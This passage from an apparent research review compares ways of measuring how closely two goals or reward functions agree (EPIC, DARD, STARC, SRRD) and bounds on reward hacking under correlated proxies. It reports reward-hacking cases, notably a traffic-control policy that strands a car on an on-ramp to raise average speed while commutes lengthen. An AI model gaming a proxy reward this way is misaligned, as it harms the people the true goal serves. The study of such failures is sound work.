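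The list probably also creates some agreement by itself, because it includes catastrophes like the asteroid strike. In a separate test, the researchers had one language model answer as various American politicians. The highest correlation was 0.98, between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The lowest, between Sanders and Donald Trump, was still positive at 0.13. In the sample question for this test, the politician chooses between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI company's model weights from deletion, a choice that hardly divides the parties.

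To study the models' politics, the researchers used a different list of 150 policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. That makes sense, because political differences show up more clearly on contested policies.

A broad list of outcomes can also make measurements look more stable. *Utility Engineering* found that each of two OpenAI models gave strongly correlated utilities when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels on the options. Hung found that differences between models depended heavily on the prompt format. Both findings can hold, because a model may consistently rank a cure above a catastrophe, which produces a high correlation between formats, while its answers to closer comparisons change with the format. Differences between models are likely to show up mainly in those closer comparisons.

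### What counts as one outcome

Equal weighting depends on how outcomes are divided, because splitting one outcome into two entries doubles its weight relative to the others. In the (3, 3) game, listing bottom twice, as two options with identical payoffs, changes the correlation from −0.25 to −0.36, while listing top twice changes it to −0.14. Zizzo acknowledges this problem and suggests merging equivalent options, but that doesn't help with options that are only nearly the same. If there are infinitely many separate outcomes, equal weights can't add up to 1, because their total is zero if each weight is zero and infinite if each is positive. Outcomes that vary continuously can be weighted uniformly, but the result depends on which quantity is used to describe them. Suppose two people disagree about how fast to drive 100 kilometres, and the options range from 50 to 100 kilometres per hour.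 Uniform weights over speed give half the weight to speeds below 75, whereas uniform weights over travel time, from one to two hours, give those speeds two-thirds.

One response is to state explicitly how much each subject matters. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) divide life into "problem areas" and let every agent give each area a weight from 0 to 1. They also assign each pair of goals a number from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be incompatible. An area's misalignment score is the average, over all pairs of agents, of this number multiplied by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights. The overall score is the plain average across areas. It isn't a correlation, since the user supplies the degree of conflict directly, but the user must still decide what to count.

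Their example involves a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. In grocery shopping, where the shopper wants convenience and low prices, misalignment is 0.09. For household goods it is 0.42, because the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases and the recommendation system's goal is to maximize the bill. The overall average is 0.26. Scoring the areas separately is useful because the average alone would hide that most of the misalignment is in household goods.

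The agents' weights show how much each agent cares about each area, so two people who disagree about the score can check whether they disagree about the weights. But the weights don't determine how to divide up the areas. If groceries became two areas, fresh food and packaged food, each with the same score of 0.09, the overall score would fall from 0.26 to 0.20 without any change in the agents' goals. Adding areas that matter little also lowers the score. Kierans and colleagues also consider a self-driving car and a pedestrian, with eight areas ranging from collisions to stop signs. If the goals of one car and one pedestrian conflict completely in every area, their score is 0.70 for pedestrian collisions but averages 0.21 across all eight areas, because the pedestrian cares little about the other seven.

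The weights also don't reflect how often each area comes up. A shopper may care a great deal about impulse purchases but make only one a year. Kierans and colleagues say that the areas remain difficult to define, especially when they overlap or when someone has to select the relevant states from infinitely many.

### Reasons to count everything

Despite these problems, equal or very broad weighting is defensible when nobody knows where the agents will act or how they will behave. A narrower weighting relies on a guess about both, which may be wrong. This is why some methods for comparing reward functions include physically impossible transitions.

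Weighting every outcome equally can reveal disagreements that are harmless now but would be harmful if circumstances changed. In the (3, 3) game, suppose an accident leaves the first player able to choose only bottom. The second player still prefers left, and choosing it now lowers the first player's payoff by 4. The correlation of −0.25 is misleading about how the original game ends, but it reflects this danger, which the cell (3, 3) alone does not show.

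Equal weighting can also be defended mathematically, because it minimizes the largest factor by which a change of circumstances could multiply any outcome's weight. With n outcomes, each has a weight of 1/n, which can grow by a factor of at most n. Any other weighting gives at least one outcome less than 1/n, and that outcome's weight could grow by a larger factor.

Equal weighting limits how much two agents with highly correlated goals can disagree about any single outcome. If both agents' utilities are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under equal weights, the average squared gap between them is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The gap on any single outcome is therefore at most √[2n(1 − ρ)], where n is the number of outcomes. In the six-outcome example this limit is about 1.5 standard deviations, and the largest actual gap, on D and F, is 1.1. The limit becomes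 weaker as the number of outcomes grows. With 500 outcomes, even a correlation of 0.99 allows a gap of 3.2 standard deviations on one of them. That could be the outcome an agent goes on to pursue, in which case agreement on the other 499 would matter little.

Equal weighting makes less sense once more is known about the environment. In the earlier example, a wall keeps the robot from square 4. Disagreement about that square matters if someone might remove the wall, but if the wall is permanent, counting the square only distorts the correlation.

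## Counting only what the environment allows

Suppose two agents have different goals for the robot on the row of four squares, where a wall separates squares 3 and 4. A step that ends on square 4 would be worth 10 to both agents. A step that ends on square 3 is worth 1 to only the first agent, and one that ends on square 1 is worth 1 to only the second. The correlation between their goals is 0.99 with equal weights on all four squares, but −0.5 with equal weights on only the first three.

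While the wall stands, the correlation of −0.5 is the better guide. The first agent would take the robot to square 3 and keep it there, and the second would leave it on square 1. Whichever agent is in control, the other gets nothing. If somebody knocks down the wall, both agents want square 4, and 0.99 becomes the better guide.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have disagreed about this choice since 2020. They usually compare two goals to find out whether a reward function learned from people matches the one those people had in mind. The four methods below, from 2020 to 2025, differ in how they treat impossible transitions.

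### Rewards that look different but favour the same behaviour

Goals are harder to compare when they play out step by step than when outcomes are one-off, because two reward functions can give quite different rewards at each step and still favour the same behaviour. One way to produce such a pair is potential-based reward shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Programmers use it to give a learning agent early hints, such as small rewards for getting closer to a target.

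The additions cancel along any path, because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same potential on leaving. In the long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no policy can change. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other addition to the rewards will change which are best in some environment.

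Shaping can badly distort an ordinary correlation. In a simulation by Wulfe and colleagues, a reward function had a correlation of only 0.18 with a shaped version of itself, though the two goals were equivalent and the correlation should have been 1.

The method that Gleave and colleagues published in 2020, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes shaping before it correlates anything. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

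C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all chosen independently. A potential at s lowers the reward for this particular move out of s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it. The term that starts from s′ does the same for the potential at s′, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then correlates the two adjusted reward functions over the coverage distribution and converts the correlation ρ to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. For the two agents with the robot, the adjustment only subtracts a constant, so with uniform weights the correlation is still 0.99 and the distance is 0.08.

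Because S and S′ are independent, the formula requires a reward for jumping from any state to any other, including from square 1 to square 4. Gleave and colleagues include such jumps deliberately, since they may become possible in another environment.

Another method correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, which avoids counting jumps the environment doesn't allow and comes closer to comparing complete outcomes. In a task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, this gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, or a correlation of 0.37, because the episodes began in different places and shaping adds a different amount for each starting place.

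### How a correlation can limit regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance puts a ceiling on regret. If the policy that is best for the second goal replaces the one that is best for the first, the first goal's total discounted reward falls by at most

16K × ‖R₁‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the first goal's rewards, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution underweights the transitions that the two best policies make. K is the largest ratio of a transition's probability at any step, under either policy, to its weight in the coverage distribution.

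Counting impossible transitions loosens this bound because it takes weight away from the possible ones, as the robot example shows. With four squares, three actions and four conceivable next squares, there are 48 conceivable transitions, and uniform coverage gives each a weight of 1/48. At any step, a best policy makes one particular transition with certainty, so K is 48. From the three squares the robot can reach, only nine transitions are possible, one for each combination of square and action. Sharing the weight evenly among those nine lowers K to 9.

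Even with K = 9, the bound is useful only for goals that are almost identical. If every reward is either 1 or −1, a change of policy can lower the return by at most 2/(1 − γ), and the bound is lower than this only when the EPIC distance is below 1/(8K). That requires a correlation above 0.9996 for K = 9, and above 0.99998 for K = 48.

There is also no matching lower bound on regret. As Gleave and colleagues point out, no measure of distance between reward functions can guarantee a minimum amount of regret in every environment. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same on average, so regret is zero however opposed the goals are.

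### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in PointMaze, a simulation in which a small mass has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward function with four learned ones. One was learned by regression on reward labels, one by comparing pairs of trajectories, and two by versions of AIRL, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. They took the coverage distribution from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two.

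The table shows their correlations with the true reward, calculated from their EPIC distances. The last column gives the true reward that a newly trained policy earned in the same maze. Numbers closer to zero are better in that column.

| Reward function | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −5.19 |
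| Regression | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | −5.47 |
| Comparisons | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.994 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.67 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −0.20 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.685 | −30.4 |

EPIC ranks the four learned reward functions in the same order under all three kinds of coverage, separating the two good ones from the two bad ones. Gleave and colleagues reasonably call this robust. But the correlations themselves are less stable. For the states-only version of AIRL, the correlation is nearly twice as high under mixed coverage as under random coverage.

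Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward function, Mirage, to defeat methods like theirs. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the true goal does. The random policy seldom gets that far, and the expert has no reason to go there, so the EPIC distance from the true reward is only 0.017 under random coverage and 0.00005 under expert coverage. Under mixed coverage it is 0.397, because the mixed policy gets round the wall and then wanders. An agent trained on Mirage is rewarded for finding the mirage state, and its return of −30.4 is about as bad as that of an agent trained on the worst learned reward.

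Adding impossible transitions does not solve this problem. Gleave and colleagues also tried a coverage distribution that picks states and next states independently, so most of its transitions are impossible. Mirage again had a correlation of 1.000 with the true reward, while the regression model, which trains a nearly expert policy, had a correlation of only 0.68. Under mixed coverage, the two figures are nearly swapped. A broad distribution helps only if it puts enough weight on transitions that the agent can reach and on which the goals differ.

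Narrow coverage also gave poor results. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a small area away from the goal, the regression model's correlation with the true reward fell to about zero. The ranking of the learned reward functions changed too, and it changed again when the coverage came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

### Staying close to possible transitions

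A learned reward function is reliable only for transitions like those in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No robot has ever done this, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary, yet EPIC would use it. Their method from 2022, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, changes the adjustment for shaping to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

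S′ is now a state that action A could lead to from s, and S″ is one that A could lead to from s′, according to a model of the environment. The last term still involves a move from S′ to S″ that may be impossible, but the two states are usually close together. The rest of the method is the same as in EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both methods in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. They first built a reward function that is equivalent to the true one for possible transitions but returns random noise for impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, with coverage from random actions, the EPIC distance between this function and the true reward was 0.642, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18, while the DARD distance was zero. A policy trained on this function did at least as well as one trained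 on the true reward.

Learned reward functions had the same problem. One that the researchers trained by regression in Bouncing Balls had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, a correlation of only 0.05, but a DARD distance of 0.028. It produced a good policy, with a return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. The regression had copied a shaped version of the true reward, which can be easier to learn from. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on impossible transitions as well, the EPIC distance dropped to 0.014, so the low correlation had come from the arbitrary values the first model gave those transitions.

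In Reacher, EPIC put two learned reward functions in the wrong order:

| Reward function in Reacher | EPIC correlation | DARD correlation | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.4 |
| Regression | 0.934 | 0.995 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.946 | 0.992 | 32.8 |

DARD ranks the two reward functions correctly, but their correlations differ by only 0.003. The one at 0.995 works almost perfectly, while the one at 0.992 fails, with a 60 per cent lower return. The correlations alone would not suggest such a large difference in performance.

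Staying close to possible transitions can also make a distance measure less reliable. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD did poorly in PointMaze, where it gave a distance of 0.195 between a regression model and the true reward, compared with 0.015 under EPIC. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, and a single step in PointMaze is so short that neighbouring transitions earn nearly the same reward. After DARD subtracts what those rewards have in common, much of what remains is noise. Making each step five times as long lowered the DARD distance to 0.016.

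A model of the environment can also leave out events that are possible but rare. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model whose training data contain hardly any collisions, so it never predicts one. Two reward functions that differ only on collisions could then have a distance of zero, unless the data used to compare them include a crash.

In practice, then, "possible" can come to mean "seen before", and a disagreement about rare disasters may disappear from the comparison.

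### Limiting regret from both sides

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) strengthened the case for ignoring impossible transitions by defining a family of distances, also called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), relative to one particular environment. They assume that every state is reachable, because unreachable states can be deleted.

STARC distances also ignore how a reward function divides its payments among the possible results of an action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 10 in one and nothing in the other is equivalent to paying 5 in both. An impossible result has a probability of zero, so what it would pay doesn't matter at all. One way to do this replaces each reward with

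E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's own probabilities and V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy would earn from s onwards. This removes shaping as well. The method then scales both adjusted reward functions to a standard size and measures how far apart they are.

Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the largest regret that can result from a change of policy that does not lower the second goal's total. Regret is the loss in the first goal's total, as a share of the difference between that goal's best and worst attainable totals. The largest regret is at most one constant times the STARC distance and at least another constant times it. A small distance therefore guarantees that regret is small, and a large distance guarantees that some such change of policy would cause large regret.

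EPIC guarantees neither when regret is measured this way. The robot example shows why the upper limit fails. Raising the value of square 4 from 10 to 1,000 for both agents reduces the EPIC distance between their goals from 0.08 to 0.0008. But because the wall remains, the first agent still loses everything it could have had when the second agent's best policy is followed. The bound that Gleave and colleagues proved holds, but only because it is proportional to the size of the rewards, and the rewards behind the wall are now much larger.

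The lower limit fails because EPIC can assign a positive distance to two goals that never differ on what the agent should do. DARD can do the same. Skalse and colleagues describe three states that repeat in a fixed order whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give zero reward for the transitions in this loop and reward different actions on transitions that cannot happen. Every policy earns zero under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

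One version of the STARC distance runs from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate (2024) use it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* because it is zero exactly when two goals rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. For the two agents with the robot, it is 0.91 with γ = 0.9. In an environment without chance, such as this one, the distance is equivalent to a correlation between the two goals, taken after removing shaping and with equal weights on the possible moves. That correlation is −0.66 over the robot's nine moves, somewhat lower than the −0.5 over its three reachable squares.

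### Does leaving out the impossible improve prediction?

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. For 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they calculated each distance and the regret from following one goal's best policy instead of the other's. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same scaling. The best scaling they report for STARC raised the correlation to 0.873.

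DARD is barely ahead of EPIC here, although it did much better in the experiments by Wulfe and colleagues. This is probably because the reward functions here were not learned from data. Their values for impossible transitions were no less reliable than the rest, so avoiding those transitions brought little benefit. With learned reward functions, DARD's main advantage was that it avoided unreliable values for such transitions.

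STARC's larger gain seems to come from leaving out transitions that cannot happen. Two of the ten best distances do not make STARC's full adjustment but weight each transition by its probability, which sets the impossible ones to zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as the adjustment. But the other details of a distance can matter even more. Keeping EPIC's adjustment for shaping but changing how the method scales and compares the rewards lowered the correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052.

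These environments were small enough for the researchers to calculate everything exactly. In Reacher, they had to estimate STARC from samples, and the results were much less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance was 0.90 instead of 0 between two equivalent reward functions, and 1.71 instead of 2 between two exactly opposite ones. The estimates were in a sensible order, but taken at face value, 0.90 would wrongly suggest that two equivalent goals differ substantially.

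### How much the weights still matter

The possible transitions still need weights, but Skalse and colleagues show that the choice of weights has a limited effect when two goals are nearly the same. They prove that if two distances each give both upper and lower bounds on regret, then in a given environment one distance always lies between a fixed fraction and a fixed multiple of the other. This includes distances that put different positive weights on the possible transitions.

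Suppose the factor is 10 in both directions. If one distance is 0.01 (a correlation of 0.9998), the other is at most 0.1, so its correlation is at least 0.98. Either way, the goals are almost the same. If the first distance is 0.3 (a correlation of 0.82), the other could be anything from 0.03 to 1, and its correlation anything from 0.998 to −1. The theorem therefore helps little in the middle of the range, where most pairs of agents are likely to be.

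The factor depends on the environment and on the two sets of weights, and it grows without limit as the weight on some possible transition approaches zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier result that the right choice of positive weights can produce almost any correlation.

### When the data cover only a few transitions

Analysts rarely have a reward for every possible transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives two reasons: analysts may have too little data, or the environment and the agent's own limitations may rule most transitions out. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of a starting square and a next square, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of these transitions.

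EPIC's adjustment becomes inaccurate when transitions are missing, because it averages over many that have no recorded reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this with eight states and a reward function that they reshaped at random 1,000 times. EPIC should give the same adjusted reward every time, and with complete data it did. The standard deviation of the adjusted reward, which should have been zero, was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

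The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages mainly from transitions that follow those in the sample. This leaves some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the shaping still left in an adjusted reward, relative to the largest size that reward could have, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's normal course.

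Nyanhongo and colleagues then tried to recognize equivalent reward functions on a larger 20-by-20 grid, where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares. Samples covered less than 10 per cent of the conceivable transitions. EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that ignored shaping, while SRRD gave distances much closer to zero, the correct value.

They also used the distances to guess which of several agents had produced a given reward function, testing 28 combinations of task and reward type in settings that ranged from computer games to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. The largest gain was in simulated drone combat, where SRRD was right 78.3 per cent of the time, against 63.7 for EPIC and 65.1 for DARD, but many of the differences were only a percentage point or two. Telling agents apart is also easier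 than predicting how much one would lose to another.

Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because it relies on value functions, which take much more computation. It is therefore unclear whether SRRD would beat STARC, the method with the strongest guarantees.

### If the environment changes

The argument for equal weighting, that circumstances may change, applies to impossible transitions too. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state. Gleave and colleagues use this example to show that good behaviour in one environment proves little about behaviour in another.

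The same problem can arise in the robot example. Two new agents could agree completely about the three reachable squares, with square 3 worth 1 to both and the other two worth nothing, but disagree about square 4, which is worth 10 to the first agent and −10 to the second. Their correlation is 1 over the reachable squares and −0.98 over all four. Leaving out square 4 correctly predicts that the agents will agree while the wall is up, but it wrongly predicts the same once the wall comes down.

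Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions on a small grid with a cliff. Both favour the same route when every move succeeds, but one favours a detour away from the edge when the floor is slippery. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, so EPIC detects a difference that the agent's behaviour on a dry floor does not show.

EPIC also passed a direct test of this kind. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in PointMaze so that policies from the original maze would run straight into it, then trained new policies in the changed maze. The two learned reward functions that had been close to the true one in the original maze produced returns of −6.30 and −5.04, about as good as the −6.59 for the true reward. The two distant ones produced −22.7 and −29.0. This is encouraging, but moving a wall is a fairly mild change, and four reward functions are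 a small sample.

Skalse and colleagues reply that the distance can be calculated for the new environment instead of the old one. This works well if somebody knows what the new environment will be. If there are several candidates, an analyst can calculate a correlation for each and report the range. For the first pair of agents, the range would run from −0.5 with the wall to 0.99 without it, which is more informative than either figure alone. When nobody can list the candidates, it is more practical to follow Gleave and colleagues, who recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. This excludes teleporting but includes transitions that haven't happened yet and might.

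### What an agent can reach depends on its abilities

Which states an agent can reach depends on the actions available to it as well as on walls. On the 10 by 10 grid, fewer than 400 transitions are possible because the agent can move only to neighbouring squares. If it could jump to any square, all 10,000 pairs of squares would be possible transitions.

An agent that gains new actions and keeps its old ones can still reach every state it could reach before, because it can ignore the new actions, and it may be able to reach more. If a robot learns to climb the wall, the correlation changes just as it would if somebody knocked the wall down. The first pair of agents would turn from rivals into allies, and the second pair from allies into rivals. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the correlation, depending on how the agents value the newly reachable states.

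All four methods take the set of actions as fixed. That is sensible for a robot arm with a known number of joints, but less so for an agent that will later get new tools, more money or more helpers. A comparison meant to last should include states the agent may be able to reach later, even if it can't reach them today. This is a better reason for broad coverage than thoroughness alone, and it doesn't require counting outcomes that no agent could ever bring about.

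An agent can become more skilled without gaining any new actions. A beginner at chess has the same legal moves as a grandmaster and can reach the same positions. A correlation over reachable positions therefore stays the same as the beginner improves, even though the positions that actually occur in the beginner's games change a great deal.

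## Counting the states a policy visits

A correlation can take a chess player's skill into account by weighting each position by how often it comes up in that player's games. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly weight each state-action pair by the share of discounted time the base policy spends in it. They call a proxy "r-correlated" with the true reward if the Pearson correlation under those weights is r, for some r above zero.

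Requiring a positive r excludes proxies that were never reasonable. Someone who optimizes the exact opposite of what they want usually gets less true reward than the base policy earns, but this isn't reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people who write a reward function usually imagine some typical behaviour and choose a measure that tracks their goal under it. Reward functions learned from data can also fit the definition, because the data come from some policy. If a learned reward's average squared error under the base policy is at most 10 per cent of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. Some earlier definitions were stricter, requiring, for example, that the proxy and the true reward differ by no more than a fixed amount in every state. Realistic proxies often fail that test because they are badly wrong about situations that rarely arise.

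### Average speed and commute time

Their traffic simulation shows how an r-correlated proxy can fail. A learning algorithm controls a few of the cars, and a standard model of human behaviour drives the rest. Some cars have to merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Under normal driving the two are correlated, because faster traffic shortens commutes.

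Average speed and short commutes diverged when the algorithm optimized average speed as the proxy. The algorithm stopped one of its cars on the on-ramp and left it there. The cars behind it could not merge, so highway traffic no longer had to slow down for them. The average speed rose, while the commutes of everyone stuck on the ramp kept getting longer. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this situation had almost no weight in the original correlation.

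### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues studied four more environments. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The base policy imitates a conventional automatic controller.

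The third environment is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy was trained on the true reward, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step. In the last environment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. The base policy is this model after training on example answers. Both rewards come from reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. The proxy's reward model has 70 million parameters, and the one for the "true" reward has 8 billion.

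In all five environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy. The table shows each policy's median true reward across five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
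| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. Policies trained on the same proxy with a penalty for moving too far from the base policy's behaviour did better than the base policy in all five environments. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which would be impossible if the true reward were unknown.

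The result also depended on what the penalty measured. The usual penalty in training language models compares the actions two policies choose in the same state. In glucose monitoring, the best result with this penalty was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. Giving a little less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over many steps it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states and actions the policy visits accounts for this, and it produced the −47.6 result. For the language model the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because each prompt gets a single answer, which doesn't affect the next prompt.

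### What a correlation guarantees when behaviour changes

A correlation under the base policy still gives some information about other policies, provided they don't behave too differently from it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) works out how low the true reward can fall. Its derivation is long, but there is a shorter one.

Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward T. If their correlation is r, then

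T = r·P + √(1 − r²)·W

where W is the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't track. W also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with P.

Now suppose somebody optimizes the proxy and its average rises by g standard deviations. The first term adds r·g to the true reward. The effect of the second term depends on how far the weights have moved, which the chi-squared divergence measures:

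C = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x)

Here p(x) is the weight of a state-action pair x under the base policy, and q(x) is its weight under the new one. C grows fast when rare pairs become common. A pair whose weight rises from 25 to 50 per cent adds 0.25 to C, while one whose weight rises from 1 to 50 per cent adds 24.

Let L = q/p be the factor by which each pair's weight grows. Under the base policy, L has an average of 1, a variance of C and a covariance of g with P. It follows that L − 1 = g·P + M, where M is uncorrelated with P and has a variance of C − g². The new average of W is the average of L·W under the old weights. Since W has an average of zero and is uncorrelated with P, this equals the covariance of M and W. A covariance can't be lower than minus the product of the two standard deviations, so the new average of W is at least −√(C − g²). The true reward therefore changes by at least

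r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(C − g²)

standard deviations. The worst case occurs when W is lowest for the pairs whose weight has grown more than their proxy reward would explain.

To check the bound on the six-outcome example, let the first agent's utility be the proxy and the second agent's be the true reward. If the base policy picks all six outcomes equally often, r is 0.81. When the first agent takes over and always picks outcome D, g is 1.47 and C is 5, so the second agent should gain at least 0.20 standard deviations. It gains 0.40, as its average utility rises from 4.5 to 6. If the base policy instead picks only outcomes C, D, E and F, equally often, r is 0.54 and the bound for the same switch to D is −0.42, which allows a loss. The second agent does lose 0.17 standard deviations, as its average utility falls from 6.5 to 6.

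Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a similar bound by applying the same inequality to P − r·T:

(1/r)·[g − √(1 − r²)·√C]

For the two switches to D, the older bound gives 0.196 and −0.50, while the newer one gives 0.202 and −0.42. The newer bound is never weaker, because for any policy there is a possible true reward, with the right correlation, under which the policy does exactly as badly as that bound allows. Despite the 1/r in the older bound, the best guarantee it can give gets worse as the correlation weakens. It can't exceed √C multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and that fraction is 0.5 for r = 0.8 but only 0.05 for r = 0.1.

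Both bounds are zero when C = g²/(1 − r²). For the newer one, this comes from simplifying r²g² = (1 − r²)(C − g²). The two bounds therefore guarantee an improvement in exactly the same cases, and differ only in how large an improvement they guarantee.

### How soon the guarantee ends

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy's values follow a normal distribution under the base policy. Suppose also that optimization moves this distribution up by g standard deviations without changing its shape, and that pairs with the same proxy value keep their relative weights. Then C = exp(g²) − 1. The last column of the table shows the result if the average true reward rose linearly with the proxy, however high the proxy went.

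| Proxy gain, g | C | Minimum change in true reward, Liu and colleagues | Minimum change, Laidlaw and colleagues | Change if the relation is a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 53.6 | −2.63 | −2.99 | 1.60 |

A proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of about 0.29, but a proxy gain of two allows a loss of about 2.6. The guarantee ends at a proxy gain of about 1.34. A much better proxy doesn't extend it far, because C grows exponentially. It ends at 1.91 with r = 0.95 and at 2.38 with r = 0.99.

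These figures are worst cases, not forecasts. To lose 2.6 standard deviations at g = 2, the true reward would have to rise with the proxy until the proxy was nearly two standard deviations above its average, then fall sharply. When the proxy was four standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 30,000 draws under the base policy, the true reward would be about 30 standard deviations below average. Many proxies do not fail that severely, but the traffic simulation shows that some do fail badly in situations that used to be rare.

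A high correlation doesn't ensure that the guarantee is useful, either. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy would improve both rewards, but their bound is never above zero. For every such r, they also construct an environment in which maximizing the bound leads to the best possible policy.

The bounds also need a value for r. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of state-action pairs and calculating a confidence interval for r. With 100 independent pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end instead of 0.8 more than halves the guarantee at g = 1.

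### Training against the worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalized method, ORPO, maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √C. Liu and colleagues instead use a method called max-min, which trains a policy to maximize the newer bound directly. They compared the two methods in the same five environments. The worst-case columns below give the bound in standard deviations of the true reward, with the base policy at zero. The other columns give the true reward, in thousands for glucose monitoring. The base policies score differently from those in the earlier table, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.

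| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, base policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose monitoring | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
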